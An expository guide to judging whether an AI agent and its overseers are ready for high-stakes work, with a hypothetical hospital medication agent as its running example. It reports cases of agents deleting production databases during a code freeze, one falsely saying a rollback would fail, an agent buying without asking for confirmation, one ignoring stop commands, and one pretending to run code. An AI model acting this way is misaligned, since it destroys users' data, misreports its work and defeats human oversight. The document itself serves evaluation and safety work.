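# Assessing and Reporting Whether an AI Agent and Its Human Overseers Are Ready for a High-Stakes Task

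## What readiness means and why a benchmark score does not show it

A readiness report is a dated document that states whether an organisation can trust a particular AI agent, overseen by particular people, with a particular task. It also gives the evidence for that answer and the conditions it depends on. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that companies already let agents change software, deal with customers and draft legal documents, and often justify this with benchmark scores. Such scores are weak grounds for trusting an agent when a mistake could lose a lot of money or harm someone's health.

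An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out work in several steps. The model by itself only produces text. The software turns some of that text into commands, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, then feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the job ends or a limit stops it. Two agents that share a model can therefore behave quite differently, so assessors test a configuration, which is one exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions and settings.

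Overseers are the people who run, review, correct or stop the agent. The word does not cover companies that build products on someone else's model, which some AI developers call operators.

Capability is what an agent can do in a test. Reliability is the probability that it succeeds on a case drawn from the task's real population, including odd and badly documented cases. (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "reliability" for qualities such as consistency and predictability, which it measures separately from the success rate. An agent that fails a task every time counts as consistent on that task.) A highly reliable agent can still have a severe failure, meaning one that causes serious or permanent harm, so assessors count severe failures separately. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that ran eleven repair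 jobs for a software developer. Ten went smoothly, but in the last one the agent deleted about 48,000 live files. The story rests on a single Reddit post, since deleted, but any agent that succeeds on ten jobs out of eleven (91%) could still ruin a project on the one it fails.

Readiness is whether a configuration and its overseers meet the stated requirements of one task under stated conditions, so a model on its own cannot be called ready or unready. The people count as much as the software. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) therefore propose judging military AI partly by its users' training, procedures and trust.

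### One model, three jobs

In June 2025 MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asked its members what evaluations they would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. For refunds, the evaluations needed depend heavily on how much of the process the agent carries out.

Suppose a shop's agent only drafts a refund decision, and an employee works out the amount and pays it. A bad draft does no harm until the employee relies on it. The shop needs to know how good the drafts are and whether employees notice the bad ones, since poor advice can make human decisions worse.

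If the agent instead prepares the payment and an employee approves it, the shop's losses depend on how many wrong proposals the employee rejects. Testing the agent alone cannot measure this, so the assessment has to include the employees who approve payments, working at their usual pace.

If an agent pays refunds itself, the shop needs much stronger evidence about the agent's errors, including those it makes when customers press for money they are not owed. The shop must also know the largest sum the agent can send and how quickly someone would notice a run of bad payments.

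*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) assigns separate levels of autonomy to proposing an action, acting after human approval, and acting alone within set limits, though the same model could do all three. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare agents to employees, who may be able to do something and still need a signature first. In their scheme, developed at ExxonMobil, an agent's capability determines the highest level of autonomy it can have. The organisation then chooses that level or a lower one after considering the possible harm, whether it can reverse the action, and who will answer for the action.

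Approval and reversibility are separate, though easy to confuse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. If a refund has gone to the wrong account, a manager's approval does not help recover it.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share of tasks an agent passes. To decide from this score whether to deploy the agent, a reader has to infer that the score reflects real capability, that the capability carries over to the actual work, and that the agent does nothing dangerous while working. Kirgis and colleagues found documented cases where each of these inferences failed.

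Their own case study is close to the refund example. The benchmark τ-Bench Airline puts an agent in the role of an airline's customer-service worker, with a simulated customer, a database and a policy to follow. The researchers read the records of 13 models' attempts and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some had answer keys that contradicted the policy, and others had ambiguous instructions or database and grading errors. With the faulty tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published scores had understated the agents' ability by about half.

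The corrected benchmark scores still did not show how often an agent would improperly grant exceptions to the airline's policy. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for an exception. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The ratio deserves little weight because there were only 13 tasks and both models are old. Still, two agents with similar scores can differ widely on the failure that would cost the company most.

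Better benchmarks would help with some of this. MLCommons acknowledges that people build most of today's benchmarks for research or for improving models, and has proposed a ladder of tests for each task, on which "capable" is a low rung. Higher rungs test whether the agent stays within its task, protects confidential information, copes with unusual circumstances and resists attack. But even a perfect test of the agent alone would leave out its overseers. As Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not*, an agent that gets 80% of cases right may be fit for use if people catch the other 20%.

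### Capable agents that failed in use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent nevertheless deleted a production database, which holds a business's real data, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work; he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. All of these measures change the system around the model. The agent had been capable enough to write software, but its configuration gave it access to data it did not need.

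In April 2026, another coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, deleted the production database of the rental-management platform PocketOS and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, is a more awkward case because OpenAI had tested for the failure that occurred. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a trial of the model, without its safeguards, on 100 tasks of the kind OpenAI expected from users. The model made 13 troublesome errors. Five of them, including a medication reminder with the wrong date, were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. OpenAI's main remedy was to have the agent ask for confirmation before actions such as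 purchases. In a test on 607 tasks, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have.

Two weeks after Operator's launch, a Washington Post columnist asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery accounts, where his credit cards were saved. Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking him, for $31.43 including fees and tip. OpenAI admitted that the agent had fallen short of its safeguards, according to his article, which was republished in the NZ Herald.

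The purchase was unsurprising given the test result. If an agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time when it should, and its misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss over 20 such actions is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss could do. It may be acceptable for groceries, but OpenAI set the agent to refuse banking transactions.

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, used an agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets a model run commands on a user's own computer. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. In posts from February 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that this had worked well on a small "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's working record, which lost her instruction. The agent began deleting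 mail. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. She had used the workflow on the toy inbox for weeks, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she had become overconfident.

Her trial had been a fair test of the agent on a small inbox, but the real task differed enough in size to make the trial a poor predictor. It also mattered that an expert overseer who was watching and trying to intervene had no stop control that worked from where she was.

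### Capability as one input

In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) generalizes from cases like these and argues that readiness is "a system property". A capable agent may lack sound instructions, monitoring, an owner, or any way to reverse its actions, and good paperwork cannot make up for an agent that does the work badly. A high capability score is therefore one input to the decision to release an agent. Bousetouane adds that certain defects should block release outright, because averaging many scores can hide them.

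The paper tests the argument on twelve configurations, covering every combination of three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and two set-ups. The minimal set-up had weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails. The full set-up improved all of these and added better reference material and evidence of governance. Over 10,000 turns of conversation, the testing software set traps for the agents and recorded how often they failed.

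| Model | Failure rate, minimal set-up | Failure rate, full set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (weak) | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (middle) | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (strong) | 48.98% | 0.84% |

With the minimal set-up, the strong model failed almost as often as the middle one, and far more often than the middle one did with the full set-up. Capability still mattered, since the weak model failed more than half the traps even with every improvement. These are failure rates on deliberate traps, so they do not predict how often the models would fail in ordinary use. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Because the two set-ups differ in many ways, the figures do not show which improvement reduced the failures.

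A second result is much less reliable. Bousetouane combines scores for behaviour, context, compliance and governance into an index, and reports that the index predicts which configurations fail a separate set of traps better than the behaviour score does. The paper's own results contradict this. All eight configurations that failed scored about 52 or less out of 100 for behaviour, and all four that passed scored 96 or more, so the behaviour score alone separates them perfectly. Bousetouane also works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software.

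The experiment gives good reason to test the whole configuration rather than the model alone, but little reason to think that governance scores improve the prediction. The case for examining permissions and human control must therefore rest on incidents like Yue's, where weeks of sensible suggestions about a small inbox were no evidence that a stop command sent from a phone would work.

### Who uses a readiness report

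When patients go home from a hypothetical hospital, an agent compares the medicines they took before admission with those the ward gave them and those the doctors have now prescribed. It corrects the medication list and sends it to the pharmacy. Pharmacists review some of the lists before they go out, but no human checks the rest. A wrong entry might be a harmless duplicate or a dose that injures someone at home before anybody looks at the list again.

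The hospital, as the deploying organisation, must decide whether to switch the agent on, for which patients and with what restrictions. It must also find enough pharmacist time for the reviews and accept responsibility for the errors that remain. Zheng and colleagues sensibly argue that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to take responsibility for.

During the shift, the pharmacists have to know which errors the agent tends to make, when to correct a list and when to stop the agent altogether. Before the launch, they also need to judge whether they can do this properly in the time they have. A report that the hospital wrote without testing them does not help them judge this.

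A regulator decides whether the evidence meets the legal requirements, and whether to allow the use, halt it or ask for more testing. It knows that the hospital may have wanted a favourable answer, so it will look closely at who ran the tests and whether anyone outside the hospital checked them.

Patients and their families may have to decide whether to ask for a pharmacist's check or challenge an entry that looks wrong. They need a plain account of what the agent does to the medication list, how likely it is that a person has looked at it, and whom to ring if a tablet they have taken for years is missing. Few will want the test statistics.

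## Defining the task and the reliability it requires

Before the hospital can test its agent, it has to write a task specification that defines the cases the agent will handle, the environment it will work in, what it may do, what counts as success and how often it must succeed. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. The specification provides the first two, and testing provides the evidence.

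Chatrath and colleagues keep the description of the work, the marking rules and the requirements in separate documents, which lets two hospitals apply different targets to the same test results. Both hospitals should fix their marking rules before testing starts, because a hospital that has seen a disappointing score may be tempted to change what counts as success. The requirements are the organisation's own assumptions, and no test can show that they are right. In a study of clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues compared agents at a target of 76% reliability. That target would need its own justification before anyone used it for patient care.

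### Cases, environment and permissions

The hospital has to define the cases more precisely than "medication lists", by saying which patients it means and whether they include people who arrive with no record of their medicines or go home on a Sunday. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) borrows a term from car certification, the "operational design domain", for the setting in which an agent should work, including its data, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside that setting, and stop, refuse or pass it on. A market research agent, for example, should refuse to deal with margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money.

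The environment includes details that seem trivial, such as the format of the records. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) reports that this format affects the results when language models do medication reconciliation, the kind of comparison that the hospital's agent makes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, advise running complete jobs in an environment as close as possible to the live one, and checking both the agent's final answer and what it changed in that environment.

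The hospital can sort actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) does. It also needs rules for when the agent should hand work to a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests several triggers, such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs that the work is going off course. The hospital has to turn these into conditions that someone can check. For example, the agent could be required to hand over when the ward chart and the discharge prescription give different doses and no note explains why. A tester can set up this case and observe what the agent does, whereas "hand over when unsure" relies on the agent to judge its own uncertainty.

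*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a justified handover as a success. That seems right, since an agent should not be penalized for refusing to guess. But if every handover counted, an agent that handed over every list would never fail. The specification therefore has to state which handovers are justified and how many the pharmacists have time to deal with.

### Success and severe failure

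A stricter marking rule can halve a system's score. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi et al., 2025) tested a medication-review system on the records of 277 patients in England. The system correctly judged whether a patient had any medication problem in 95.7% of cases, but it got everything right, including the problems and the remedy, in only 46.9%. It ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025 that newer models have overtaken, but the two rules would still measure different things with a better model.

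The rule also has to catch medicines that are missing from the list. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, the models were on average better at avoiding false entries than at finding every medicine, in all 20 combinations of model and record format. Graders who check only the listed entries will miss omissions, which were the models' more common mistake.

Sometimes the agent's method matters as well as its answer. In one audit that Chatrath and colleagues used, the agent must determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. To do this, it has to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a measure of kidney function), establish when the scan took place and look at the right period afterwards. Nearly half of the correct answers across all the audits are "yes", so an agent could skip these steps and still score well by guessing. Chatrath and colleagues therefore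 suggest counting a run as successful only if the verdict is correct and the process has no disqualifying defect. But if the hospital fails an agent for opening records in an unusual order, it will reject good lists, so the rule should cover only steps that could hurt someone if the agent skipped them.

Someone with local knowledge also has to decide what the correct answer is. Normand and colleagues describe a woman who was taking two tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, one of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg. The system flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one, but her doctor had intended the combined dose, which no single tablet provides. The clinician who graded the system could see its answers while judging each case, and the researchers think this inflated the clinician's agreement with the system. The hospital's graders should settle on the correct list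 before they see the agent's.

Severe failures need their own definition, based on what would probably happen if the patient followed the list. Waiting for actual injuries would take longer and would miss errors that someone happened to catch. Normand and colleagues graded 178 failures this way. About 92% would have caused no harm or mild harm, 7.5% would have caused moderate harm, and one was potentially severe. Their "moderate" category includes permanent harm, so a hospital that used the same labels and counted only failures above "moderate" as severe would leave out some permanent injuries.

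### Stakes, reversibility and reach

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sets out three factors for deciding how closely an organisation should monitor an agent as it works: the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning the tools, memory and freedom that determine what it can affect. The same factors help an organisation decide what to require of the agent in the first place.

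Any task that affects a person's health counts as high stakes, while scheduling and summarising count as low stakes. Higher stakes require a stricter limit on severe failures, but not always a higher overall success rate, because many of an agent's mistakes may be harmless even in a hospital.

Whether an action can be reversed affects when it has to be checked. The Partnership on AI classifies sending a communication as irreversible. A pharmacist who reviews a list the next morning cannot help a patient who took the wrong tablet the night before. If the pharmacy held each list for a few hours, the hospital could tolerate more errors in the lists when they were sent, provided someone reliably found them during the wait.

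An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than an agent with a fixed set of tools, so the hospital would have more to test. Removing a permission is often easier than proving that an agent uses it safely. For example, the Replit agent that deleted a live database could not have done so without access to it.

### How reliable the work must be

These factors show whether a requirement should be stricter or looser, but not what number to set. An organisation can derive a number from the harm it will tolerate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes how safety engineers do this. They identify the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and design safeguards to bring each excessive risk down to that level. Each safeguard gets a target for its probability of failure on demand, which is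 the chance that it does not work when needed. For example, if a shop's refund agent attempts five large wrong payments per 1,000 refunds and the shop will tolerate one per 1,000, the safeguard may miss at most one in five of those payments.

This method starts from what people care about, and it allows a strict limit on dangerous errors and a looser one on trivial errors. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that for many uses of AI, such as urgent medical triage, society has no agreed failure rate and no accident record to derive one from. It calls for public deliberation, arguing that engineers should not settle the question alone and companies should not certify themselves.

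The method also depends on knowing how often an error leads to harm, and the evidence on that can be limited. *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* (Jošt, Kerec Kos et al., 2024) compared a Slovenian hospital ward where pharmacists reconciled patients' medicines with wards that gave standard care. The pharmacists' patients had far fewer clinically important errors, but they were no less likely to need unplanned care in the next 30 days. The trial had about half the planned number of patients, and the pharmacists' ward took more emergency admissions, so the errors may have caused harm that the trial could not detect, and a hospital could not use its results to calculate a safe error rate.

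The hospital could instead start from how well people do the job now. This is easy to explain, and it fits the hospital's choice between using the agent and keeping its present arrangements. Often, though, nobody has measured their performance. A hospital may know how many incidents its staff reported but not how many lists were wrong.

Published figures cannot fill the gap, because they depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Jošt and colleagues counted every unintended change to a patient's medicines, and every deliberate change that the discharge letter did not explain. They then graded the errors for importance. Turned round to show the patients without errors, their results are:

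| Care | Patients with no error | Patients with no clinically important error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.2% | 38.1% |
| Pharmacist-led | 66.7% | 90.7% |

All four figures are below 95%, the share of correct lists that the invented hospital requires. An agent that did as well as these pharmacists would fail the hospital's test under either definition.

Other studies give different baselines. Kirwan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence*, found clinically significant errors in 19.9% of 432 patients in Dublin, all of whom took at least five regular medicines. An error counted as clinically significant if four assessors rated its potential harm at an average of at least 5 out of 10. *Medication Reconciliation at Discharge from Hospital*, a 2015 systematic review, includes a study that found unintended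 discrepancies in only 5.4% of discharge reports.

The Dublin trial also shows why a hospital should measure what its staff do rather than assume they follow its procedures. The new service was supposed to give every patient a pharmacist's reconciliation at discharge, but only six patients, 2.4% of the group, received one.

If present care is poor, an agent can beat even a well-measured baseline and still be dangerous. An agent may also repeat one mistake across hundreds of patients before anyone notices, whereas a tired pharmacist's mistakes are more scattered. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers of the most advanced AI models already judge risk against inconsistent baselines, of which human performance is only one. A report that relies on a human comparison should therefore describe it fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests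 of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under, details that would also be useful to a hospital. If there was no human comparison, the report should explain why.

Existing safety standards include reliability targets that experts have already debated. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation certification, which aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the industrial standard IEC 61508, which sets stricter targets for more dangerous failures. Aviation also allows milder failures to occur more often. The limit for a minor failure, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, is one per 1,000 flight hours, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025).

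These numbers are hard to apply because they were set for other activities. Aviation counts failures per flight hour, while the invented hospital counts them per medication list, and there is no way to convert one unit into the other. The hospital's limit of fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 lists therefore cannot be equated with aviation's limit for minor failures, even though the figures look similar. A hospital also could not test enough lists to verify a limit of one failure in a billion. Standards written for AI are of little help, since *Bounding the Black Box* finds that almost all of them govern how developers build and manage a system without specifying an acceptable failure rate.

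The practice of setting a separate limit for each level of severity does carry over from aviation. The hospital should probably base its limit for severe failures on how much harm is tolerable. It should then have its own pharmacists work through the same cases, marked by the same rule, to find out whether its target for correct lists is realistic.

### The hospital's specification

The figures below are invented. A real specification would name the software and the wards and justify the two numbers in the last row.

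| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cases | All adults going home, on any day of the week, including those with incomplete records |
| Environment | The hospital's live record system and its link to pharmacies |
| Permitted | Read the patient's pre-admission medicines, ward chart and discharge prescription; correct the list to match the doctors' decisions; send it to the patient's pharmacy |
| Prohibited | Change a prescription; open another patient's record; alter the rule that selects lists for review |
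| Handover to a pharmacist | A record is missing; two records conflict and no note explains why; a tool fails; the patient is outside the scope |
| Success | Every medicine, dose and instruction matches the doctors' decisions, nothing is missing, and the list explains each change since admission; the agent consulted all three records and sent the list to the right pharmacy |
| Severe failure | An error or omission that would probably cause serious or permanent harm if the patient followed the list |
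| Required reliability | At least 95% of lists correct, and fewer than one severe failure per 1,000 lists |

Both requirements apply to lists as they reach the pharmacy, so an error that a pharmacist corrects beforehand does not count against them.

The two numbers are stricter together than either looks alone. An accuracy of 95% allows 50 wrong lists per 1,000, but fewer than one of those may be severe. In the study by Normand and colleagues, about 8% of failures would have caused moderate harm or worse. If the hospital's errors followed the same pattern, about four of the 50 wrong lists would be of that kind, and only about 0.3 would be potentially severe. The tasks differ, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that the same agent could pass or fail depending on how the hospital defines "severe".

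### Checking that the tests match the claim

A careful specification does little good if the test cases are easier than the real ones. Normand and colleagues scored their system from 0 to 1 on each patient, and it averaged 0.83 for people taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for people taking 15 or more. A hospital could therefore raise its agent's score considerably by testing it on healthier patients. Excluding cases can also raise the score. The researchers dropped 23 of their 300 cases because of poor or insufficient data, which is reasonable in a study, but a working agent would still have to handle such cases. A reader should compare the test cases with an ordinary month's discharges, by age and number of medicines, and check how many cases the testers removed and why.

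Another mistake is to substitute a convenient benchmark for the task. On the MLCommons ladder, a good score on a research benchmark suggests only that an agent deserves a proper test (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*). For example, the 95.7% that Normand and colleagues report measures only whether the system noticed that something was wrong. It does not show that such a system meets the hospital's 95% requirement, even though it is a higher figure and concerns medication safety. Readers can catch this mistake by comparing the benchmark's pass rule with the specification's success rule and checking whether an agent could satisfy one and fail the other.

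The claimed scope can also be wider than the tests. A report may call an agent ready for "medication management" when it has only reconciled discharge lists on one ward. Chatrath and colleagues limit any claim to the population from which the test cases came, and McGregor and colleagues think no reliability claim is possible without a list of supported tasks and contexts. Huo and colleagues note that no accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so the reader has to compare the scope with the tests item by item. The report should cite test cases for each patient group, tool and permission in the claimed scope. If the agent only drafted lists during the trial, for example, the results don't show how often it would send one to the wrong pharmacy.

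## Testing the agent on the task

To test the agent, the invented hospital draws 600 past discharges at random and copies each patient's records as they stood when the agent would have started work. Pharmacists write the correct list for every patient before anyone runs the agent. These cases are held out, meaning that the people who write the agent's instructions and choose its settings never see them. If they kept adjusting the instructions until the agent did well on these 600 lists, it would probably do worse on new ones.

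*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions a test must meet before anyone can infer from it how a system will behave in use. There must be enough cases, they must resemble the real ones, and the results must carry over to cases outside the test. A bigger sample helps only with the first condition.

The hospital may want extra cases from patients on insulin or blood thinners, because an error with these drugs can kill. It should report the results for these cases separately or weight each group by its share of ordinary discharges. Otherwise, the overall error rate will not reflect the hospital's real mix of patients. The hospital should also set the minimum acceptable results before the first run, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* advises.

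### What to measure besides the success rate

A success rate leaves out much of what the hospital would want to know. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, organise the rest into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and changes of wording. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Five are especially useful here:

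| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 4 successes in 5 runs: (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without them, capped at 1 | 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75 |
| Calibration | 1 − Σ (n_b ÷ N) × g_b, where confidence band b holds n_b of the N results and g_b is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy | One band, 90% confident and 60% accurate: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
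| Ranking of successes above failures (AUROC) | Of all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the success had the higher confidence | Successes at 90% and 60%, a failure at 70%: 1 of 2 pairs = 0.5 |
| Harm severity | 1 − the average weight of each offending task's worst violation (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | One low, one high: 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times.

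Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought small gains in reliability.

The way they score reliability may explain part of that result. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, partly because it failed consistently. The agent with the best overall score got 0.83. Most agents also scored near the maximum for coping with faults. An average of such metrics has little room to rise, and the hospital would learn more from the separate scores.

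The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. They also set the models' "temperature" to zero where they could. This removes most of the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the scores suggest. Anyone comparing scores should also check which version of the study they come from, because the original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers corrected it after four readers noticed the mistake.

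### Running each case more than once

An agent can get a list right on one run and wrong on the next, even with the same records and instructions. A common measure of consistency is the chance that the agent succeeds on all k attempts. If each run succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Likewise, if eight patients leave a ward in one morning and each list has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is a 57% chance that at least one patient goes home with a wrong list.

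Repeated runs of the same task are rarely independent, because some tasks are hard every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have got only about 0.03% of them right all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts but got only 10.9% of tasks right every time. The two models were about 15 points apart in average success and 37 points apart in the share of tasks they got right every time.

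The strongest models are often much more consistent than small ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks five times each. Requiring success on all five runs lowered the leading models' success rates by 1.8 to 3.8 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 26.3 points. Consistency also varies by task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives consistency scores of 0.84 on the structured airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, so the hospital can't assume that an agent will be as consistent with medication lists as it was on other tasks.

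Even the newest models differ in how consistently they perform. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5. The hospital's agent sends each list once, so consistency matters more. A stable overall score does not guarantee consistency on each task. Claude Fable 5.1's total barely changed from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's.

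Since each patient gets only one list, the hospital should calculate its main success rate from one run per case. It can use repeat runs to learn whether the agent fails on the same cases each time. If the agent always fails on patients who use skin patches, the hospital can exclude those patients or have a pharmacist do their lists, but there is no such group to exclude if the agent fails on a different tenth of the lists each time.

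### Faults and reworded instructions

In live use, databases time out and doctors write the same order in different ways, but few developers test for such problems. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, speed, resilience and similar qualities, and most of those concern security.

Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. Averaged over the two benchmarks, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 92% of their accuracy. However, the researchers' published code retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing the fault to the agent. On those figures, a fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the test was milder than the 20% fault rate suggests.

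*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained realistic hazards, over 202,290 runs. The success rate of the five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3% when hazards were added. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a ranking from a test without hazards may not hold in a workplace that has them. For every model that was run four times, most of the loss came from tasks it no longer solved on any attempt, so retrying would not have helped on those tasks.

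To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. The hospital should vary its records as well as its instructions. One doctor may write "1 tab mane" and another "one tablet every morning", and a stopped drug may be crossed out on the chart or left off it. A pharmacist should check that each rewritten record still means the same thing, since a careless rewrite can change a dose.

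The hospital's specification requires the agent to hand over to a pharmacist when a record is missing or a tool fails. An agent that guesses the contents of a missing ward chart should therefore fail the test, even if it guesses correctly. A timeout on the pharmacy link just after the agent has sent a list deserves particular attention, because the agent might send a second list without checking whether the first arrived.

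The hospital should keep these deliberate faults out of its main success rate. The 600 ordinary cases already contain faults about as often as real records do, and adding more would make the agent look worse than it is.

### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

If an agent's confidence were informative, the hospital could send pharmacists the lists the agent was least sure of, though it would still have to choose a cut-off. A calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the lists it rates at 80%. Ranking measures whether the agent is more confident about good lists than bad ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Ranking is more important for selecting lists, because the hospital can correct the figures of an agent that is consistently overconfident, but no correction helps if the agent is equally confident about good and bad lists.

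The most accurate agent in Princeton's table had 80.0% accuracy but scored only 0.54 for ranking. Calibration has improved in recent models, but on the airline tasks most agents' confidence still predicted which answers were wrong no better than chance.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that five coding agents, running models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, were underconfident. They succeeded on 93% of runs, but when asked after each task how confident they were, they gave an average of 32.1%. If the hospital's agent were similarly underconfident, a rule that sent every list below 50% confidence to a pharmacist could send most of the good lists too. The hospital therefore has to measure both calibration and ranking on its own cases.

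### Checking how the agent did the work

An agent's closing message is weak evidence that it did the job. In tests by Li and colleagues, many failed attempts ended normally, after actions that the software had accepted. Their test therefore compares the databases before and after each attempt, and passes the agent only if it made every required change and no others. An agent that sent a perfect list to the right pharmacy but also altered another patient's record would fail.

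The records of an attempt can also show that an agent reached a correct answer through a faulty procedure. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote checklists of the steps required for each of 20 research tasks, then tested three agents. On a question about Formula One results, the agent running GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but added up the points itself instead of using a calculator tool as required. GPT-4.1-mini followed 97% of the procedure, weighted by importance, but got the answer wrong. o3-mini pretended to run code. All three models are old, and 20 tasks are too few to estimate how often such problems occur.

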